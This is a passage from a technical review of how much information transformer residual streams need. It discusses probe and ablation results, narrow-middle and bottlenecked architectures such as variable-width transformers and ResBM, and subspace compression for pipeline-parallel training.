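Probes usually worked best on a middle layer, but they worked nearly as well on the last layer. The two highest scores, for "yes" and "no", contain almost no information about an unmentioned person. Most of the filtering therefore happens only when the model turns its last vector into an answer. These models did not need to discard the rest of the scene to answer.

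How much information the middle layers appeared to hold again depended on the decoder. When Fedzechkina and colleagues used a tuned lens to translate the middle layers into token scores, those scores almost always revealed less than the final ones. A linear probe recovered more from the same layers than the lens did.

The extra information may still be relevant, since a user might ask about the person next. Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge that the right target for an information bottleneck is unclear in a general-purpose model.

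Toy transformers allow a cleaner test because the experimenter knows exactly when a fact stops mattering. One small model learned to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and produces a token at each step. A coin flip influenced the sequence for a while and then stopped affecting it, but the residual stream still contained the outcome long afterwards. Removing the direction that encoded the outcome sharply increased the loss while the coin still mattered, and had no effect on prediction once it didn't.

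Narrowing the residual stream did not by itself make the model drop the coin, probably because attention could recompute the result from earlier tokens. When the sequence contained many obsolete coins, however, narrower models did start to drop them, beginning with the oldest. In this setting, the model dropped irrelevant information only when it ran short of space.

The layers where a small model compresses can also change. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Residual Stream Compression, Expansion, and Complexity Through Erank*, trained toy transformers on modular addition (addition that wraps around at a fixed number). When the first layer was frozen, compression moved to later layers and the model still learned the general rule.

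### Removing directions from a working model

Probes show what a decoder can read, but not what the model uses. A more direct test is to remove part of the residual stream and continue the forward pass. Salfati did this in GPT-2 by keeping only the highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8.

| Directions kept (of 768) | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
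| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Discarding 0.1% of the variance tripled perplexity, so the weak directions, which hardly affect matrix-based entropy, carry much of the information the model needs for prediction. Massive activations probably explain part of this, because the leading direction in GPT-2 mostly reflects the first token and may carry little information about the others. Perplexity also rose because each altered block passed unfamiliar inputs to the next.

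Salfati compared the 128 highest-variance directions at block 15 of Mistral 7B with the 128 that best predicted the last block's output. The two sets overlapped by only 4%. Two random sets of that size in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3%, so variance was almost useless for identifying the directions that best predicted the output.

Salfati's explanation is less convincing. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to noise along it, finds roughly equal sensitivity in all 768 directions of GPT-2, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is equal, this definition makes importance exactly as concentrated as variance, and the perplexity results contradict that.

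Removing single features does much less damage. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied GPT-2 on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Anna". It used a sparse autoencoder to find features at layer 9 that respond to particular names. Before removal, the right name's score was on average 3.71 higher than the wrong one's. Removing the feature for the right name reduced this gap by an average of 0.67 and had essentially no effect on sentences with other answers.

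With fifteen of these features removed at once, the model was still right 98% of the time. Each feature contributed to the prediction, but the model did not depend on any one of them. The autoencoder may have missed other directions that encode the name. The removal also affected only the last position, so later attention heads could still copy the name from where it first appeared.

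## What happens when the middle is forced to be narrow

Removing directions from a trained model damages it, but that model was never trained to work without them. If the middle layers have more dimensions than they need, a model trained from the start with a narrow middle should predict text about as well as an ordinary one.

Researchers have narrowed the middle in two ways. Some let the middle layers work on fewer coordinates of the residual stream while the rest pass by unchanged. Others shrink the stream itself. Only the second method limits how much information gets through, because everything the later layers receive has to fit into fewer numbers.

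### Narrower layers in a wider stream

In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues varied the width of the layers while keeping the number of layers and parameters fixed. At 500 million parameters, they compared an ordinary transformer with models that widened with depth, narrowed with depth, bulged in the middle or narrowed in the middle. The narrow middle consistently gave the lowest loss, although they had expected the bulge to work best because researchers often associate the middle layers with meaning.

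In the chosen schedule, each layer is narrower than the one before by a constant factor until three quarters of the way up the stack, where the width is 0.3 times that of the ordinary model. The layers then widen again until the last is as wide as the first. To keep the total number of parameters the same, the layers at both ends have to be wider than in the ordinary model. With 2 billion parameters, the ordinary model has 40 layers of width 1,600. The variable model narrows to 480 at layer 30, and its width formula gives about 3,000 for the first and last layers.

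This shape saves some computation even when the parameter counts match. A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so two layers of widths 7 and 1 have as many parameters as two of width 5 (49 + 1 = 25 + 25), but their average width is 4. The computation needed to compare tokens in attention and the memory for keys and values are proportional to width, so both fall when the average width does.

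| Parameters | Loss, constant width | Loss, narrow middle | Change in average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 | −10.0% |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 | −11.0% |
| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 | −10.5% |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 | −10.9% |

At 2 billion parameters, the difference of 0.025 nats means a perplexity about 2.5% lower, and training took 2.5% less computation. Wu and colleagues fitted curves of loss against computation and estimated from them that a model with a narrow middle could reach the ordinary 2-billion-parameter model's loss with 22% less computation. The 22% refers to arithmetic operations. The saving in time would be smaller with current software, which works best when all layers have the same shape.

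The schedule came from a search over models with up to 1 billion parameters. The constant-width model had no shape to tune, so the comparison slightly favours the narrow middle at those sizes. The 2-billion-parameter model wasn't part of the search but still improved on its constant-width counterpart. Its average accuracy on 11 language tests was also higher, at 57.2% against 56.1%. A mixture-of-experts version had a lower loss than its constant-width counterpart but the same average accuracy.

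### What bypasses the narrow layers

Each layer in this design reads and writes only the first part of the residual stream. The other coordinates keep their values until a wider layer uses them again. In the 2-billion-parameter model, coordinate 1,600 goes unused from about layer 12 to layer 36. At the narrowest layer, 480 coordinates are in use and roughly 2,500 others carry earlier results past it.

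The whole stream is therefore nearly twice as wide as the ordinary model's. The results so far show that the middle layers can compute with fewer coordinates, but the model may still need the rest for storage.

Wu and colleagues tested this at 500 million parameters by changing what happens when the layers widen again.

| Source of the extra coordinates | Loss |
|---|---|
| Their last values, carried forward | 3.099 |
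| Zeros | 3.124 |
| No narrowing (constant width) | 3.138 |
| A learned projection of the narrower vector | 3.150 |

If the extra coordinates start again from zero, the stream actually shrinks at every token position, so attention in later layers can't retrieve the discarded values from other positions. Carrying the values forward instead lowers the loss by 0.025, almost two thirds of the total advantage over constant width.

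But the model that discards them still beats the ordinary one by 0.014, because it gains more from the wider layers at the ends than it loses in the middle. This is good evidence that full width in the middle is a poor use of parameters, but it doesn't show that the extra width is worthless.

The learned projection had a higher loss than zeros, even though a projection with all its weights at zero would produce the same result. The difference is therefore probably due to how hard the projection was to train. Wu and colleagues report the best of several width settings for each of the three methods, so the narrowest layers may not have been equally narrow in all of them.

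### Whether the valley disappears

The constant-width model with 2 billion parameters has the usual compression valley, with entropy near zero in the middle. In the variable-width model, entropy falls in the early layers but then stays well above zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that a narrow middle prevents the representation from collapsing.

This entropy measures the whole stream, including idle coordinates, which still hold values from earlier layers and can make the narrow layers look more varied than they are. Suppose the active coordinates have a squared total of 100, all in one direction, and the idle ones have a squared total of 10 in each of 90 directions. If the two parts vary independently across tokens, the full matrix has an effective rank of about 79 (using σ² scaled to sum to 1), while the active part alone has a rank of 1.

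If one token's vector were a thousand times longer than the others, as in many ordinary models, it would still dominate the spectrum whether or not the idle coordinates were included. The higher entropy therefore suggests that no single token dominates this model's stream to the same degree. To find out whether the other tokens are also more spread out, researchers would have to measure only the active coordinates and leave out the longest vectors.

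The logit lens has a similar problem. Wu and colleagues found that its predictions changed more gradually across the middle of the variable-width model. The output matrix uses 1,600 coordinates, but the narrowest layer can change only 480 of them, so the architecture itself causes some of this stability.

The activity of the MLP neurons is better evidence, because it doesn't involve idle coordinates. By about layer 10 of the constant-width model, the participation ratio of the neurons' squared activations is below 5% of the number of neurons. The variable-width model keeps about 1,000 neurons in effective use through its middle layers. A few enormous activations could distort this ratio, but Wu and colleagues also counted how often each neuron's activation exceeded 0.1, and the variable-width model used its neurons more evenly by that count too.

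A layer with fewer neurons may have to use each one more often. The training loss did not penalize collapse, so the higher entropy is a by-product of the architecture and may not be the reason the predictions improved.

### Forty numbers per token

Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *ResBM*, narrowed the residual stream itself far more severely, from 4,096 coordinates to 40 or 32. They wanted to reduce the data that computers send each other when training one model over ordinary internet links. Each computer runs a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and sends the residual stream to the next computer.

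Let x be a token's vector before the last MLP of a stage. At a boundary with 40 coordinates, the model works as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a small two-layer network, reduces the MLP's output from 4,096 numbers to 40.
2. The model adds these to the first 40 coordinates of x. Only the resulting vector, s, crosses the boundary.
3. On the other side, a decoder expands s to 4,096 numbers for the next attention sublayer.
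4. The new residual stream is s followed by 4,056 zeros, plus the output of that attention sublayer.

In this design, the later layers get all their information about the text through a bottleneck of 40 numbers per token. In a 16-bit format, that is 640 bits. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so there is plenty of room for context as well.

The main model had about 2 billion parameters and eight transformer blocks, each with one attention sublayer and one MLP, and a boundary after every block but the last. A larger model had 3.5 billion parameters and 16 stages. In both, the narrow version's loss settled about 0.24 to 0.30 nats above that of an uncompressed model, which corresponds to a perplexity 27 to 35% higher. This difference is much larger than the gains from variable width. It appeared early and then stayed roughly constant.

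These runs were short. The 2-billion-parameter models were trained on about 5 billion tokens, or 2.5 per parameter, compared with 50 per parameter in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Aboudib and colleagues also trained each configuration only once.

Most of the comparisons match training time instead of the number of tokens. With 40 coordinates, the eight-stage compressed model ran at roughly 75 to 85% of the baseline's speed because its simulated internet link was much slower, so it had trained on less text after the same amount of time. This can't account for most of the gap, because the gap was still about 0.3 in the comparison at 3.5 billion parameters, which matched the number of tokens.

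Changing the optimiser from Adam to Muon, a newer alternative, also shrank the gap by 0.03 to 0.04 nats. After 17 billion tokens, the 40-coordinate model trained with Muon matched the loss of the uncompressed model trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam. An uncompressed model trained with Muon still had a lower loss.

### A single bottleneck at mid-depth

Seven bottlenecks in eight blocks compress much more than the middle of the network. Aboudib and colleagues also trained a model with only one bottleneck, after the fourth block. The second half of this model receives about 1% of the usual number of coordinates per token, but the model's loss was much closer to that of the uncompressed model than the seven-bottleneck model's was.

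This is the most direct evidence that a transformer can learn to pass most of the information it needs through a very narrow middle. Much of the performance loss in the main experiments must come from compressing the stream repeatedly, or from compressing it near the input and output. The remaining gap means that limiting the middle to 40 coordinates still hurts performance, at least after this much training.

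This result comes from one run and may not generalize. Aboudib and colleagues didn't try a model with one bottleneck at another depth, so the middle may be no better than an early or late layer. Their model is also unusually wide and shallow. It has eight blocks, while many models of similar size have several times as many. Its halfway point comes after only four rounds of attention, so the computation there may differ from that in the middle of a 32-layer model.

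A larger test used an 8-billion-parameter model and a less extreme layout, with six boundaries that passed 52 of 5,120 coordinates. The gap was about 0.15 nats after 11 billion tokens.

### Failure to train is different from lack of room

An earlier design called SWARM uses the same encoder and decoder but compresses the whole stream, so it has no direct path for the first 40 coordinates. In this comparison it had the same number of parameters. With seven boundaries and AdamW, its loss stayed near its starting value.

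The two designs send the same number of values across each boundary, so SWARM did not fail for lack of capacity. Aboudib and colleagues attribute the failure to the interrupted skip path, which normally helps training signals travel back through the network. Their explanation is supported by the fact that SWARM trained better the fewer boundaries it had. It also trained with seven boundaries when Muon was used, although its loss remained far above the other methods'. A high loss in a narrow model is therefore weak evidence that the model needed more dimensions.

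### Restricting every layer to the same directions

Another approach restricts the layers instead of adding an encoder. *Subspace Networks* (2025), from Pluralis Research, chooses a small set of directions in advance and makes the layers write only along them. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes the resulting stream as the token embedding plus updates that all lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. The embeddings vary in many more directions, but the receiving computer can look them up by token number, so the sender transmits only each token's number and the coordinates of its updates in the subspace. No information is lost in transmission, so any harm to the model's performance comes from restricting the layers.

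*Subspace Networks* claims up to 99% compression without harming training, but later tests contradict this. In Aboudib and colleagues' experiments with eight or more stages, the gap to an uncompressed model kept growing and reached 0.40 to 0.45 nats. Adding restricted layers until the parameter counts matched didn't help. At 8 billion parameters, the gap was smaller, at 0.19 nats, and did not clearly grow.

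Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, also found that restricting the layers substantially hurts performance. Their own method leaves the layers unrestricted and learns a separate projection for each boundary between pipeline stages. The table gives validation losses for both methods with eight stages and compression to 256 coordinates.

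| Parameters | Width | Uncompressed | Learned projections | Shared subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1,024 | 3.13 | 3.165 | 3.40 |
| 500 million | 1,536 | 2.84 | 2.84 | 3.12 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 2.68 | 2.73 | 3.08 |

Learned projections to a quarter or an eighth of the width increase the loss by at most 0.05 nats. They select different directions at different boundaries, which may partly explain why a single shared subspace does worse.

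These projections don't have to carry the current token's identity. As in *Subspace Networks*, the sending side transmits the token's ID separately, and the receiving side uses it to add a learned vector for that token. When Janson and colleagues removed these vectors from the smallest model, its loss rose from 3.165 to 3.209, compared with 3.134 for the uncompressed model. Sending the token's identity separately thus eliminates more than half of the loss that compression adds. Aboudib and colleagues' bottleneck doesn't do this, so its 40 numbers have to represent both the token and its context.

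Some kinds of damage can also leave average loss almost unchanged. With learned projections and eight stages, the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6% on four multiple-choice tests, not far below the uncompressed model's 44.1%. A variant that also replaced the 256 numbers with entries from a small codebook had almost the same loss, 2.74, but averaged only 32.7%, which is close to guessing. Because the loss changed so little, the large drop in scores could be due to a problem in how the codebook worked during the tests.

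### Models adapt to the space they have

After subtracting the token embeddings from an ordinary 150-million-parameter model, Janson and colleagues found that 250 of the 1,024 directions held at least 99% of the sum of squares at every boundary. This seems to explain why compression to 256 coordinates does so little harm, although a model they trained with a random set of 256 directions, fixed throughout, had a loss of 3.167, barely above the 3.156 of the learned projections.

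The fixed projection works because the rest of the model adapts to it. In a separate measurement, 128 randomly chosen directions would initially hold about an eighth of the squared total on average. Their share rose to 36% during training, while the share held by learned directions reached about 80%. Low loss in a constrained model therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary model already keeps its information in so few directions.

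A model that adapts to a constraint can come to depend on it. When Janson and colleagues removed the projection from trained Subspace Networks, giving their layers access to the full width, the loss rose by 3.4 to 8.3 nats, and several models did worse than uniform guessing.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) found a smaller version of the same effect in lenses with learned maps. Cutting a trained map for GPT-2 Small to its 64 strongest directions increased its error, measured as divergence from the model's final predictions, by 54%. When a map was limited to 64 directions from the start of training, its error was within 7% of the full map's.

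### Truncating a trained model

The same distinction helps explain why truncation did so much damage in Salfati's GPT-2 experiment. The experiment also altered six blocks at once, so errors could build up.

Salfati measured this build-up in a related experiment that replaced whole blocks with linear maps. Replacing only the last block of Mistral 7B with a map of rank 773 raised perplexity by 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs to the maps above it, which had been fitted to the original inputs.

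Truncation does less harm if the residual stream stays intact. *SymTorch* (2026) projected only the inputs and outputs of MLPs onto their leading principal components. It tested layers 7, 14 and 21 of a 28-layer model and settled on 32 components for the input and 8 for the output. The skip connection still carries the full stream past each MLP, so these small numbers describe what an MLP needs to contribute rather than what the model has to store.

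*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave a pretrained model sequences from hidden Markov models. It then trained linear probes on the residual stream at each layer to recover the best possible estimate of the Markov model's hidden state. The probes used either the leading 4 to 128 principal components of each layer or all 2,048. Most of the available information was in the first 64 to 128 components, and harder sequences needed more components.

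The probes did worst in the middle layers when they were limited to a few components. The estimate was spread over many directions in those layers, but concentrated in the leading ones in the early and late layers. A low effective rank in the middle would suggest the opposite. One possible reason is that massive activations take up the leading components there. However, the experiment measures only what a linear probe can read, and the task is much simpler than ordinary text.

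Delisle and Tan avoided the problem of massive activations by keeping the first principal component exactly. They then measured how well 64 more numbers per token could describe the rest of a middle layer. They tried the next 64 principal components, the 64 components with the largest values for each token, and 64 features per token from a sparse autoencoder. The table shows how much of the remaining variance each method missed. The last column gives the increase in next-token loss when the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the original vectors.

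| Model | Next 64 components | Best 64 components per token | 64 features per token | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% | 0.07 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74% | 64% | 28% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 23% | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 21% | 0.06 |

Apart from the dominant direction, the middle layers' activations clearly don't lie in a fixed 64-dimensional space. But 64 numbers per token preserve most of the model's predictive ability if each token can use its own set of directions. Each token needs only a small part of the space, but different tokens need different parts, so removing the same directions for all of them does far more damage than letting each token keep its own. The choice of directions also carries information. Llama's autoencoder has 16,384 features, and specifying which 64 are active can take about 600 bits, almost as much as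 the 640 bits in Aboudib and colleagues' 40 numbers.
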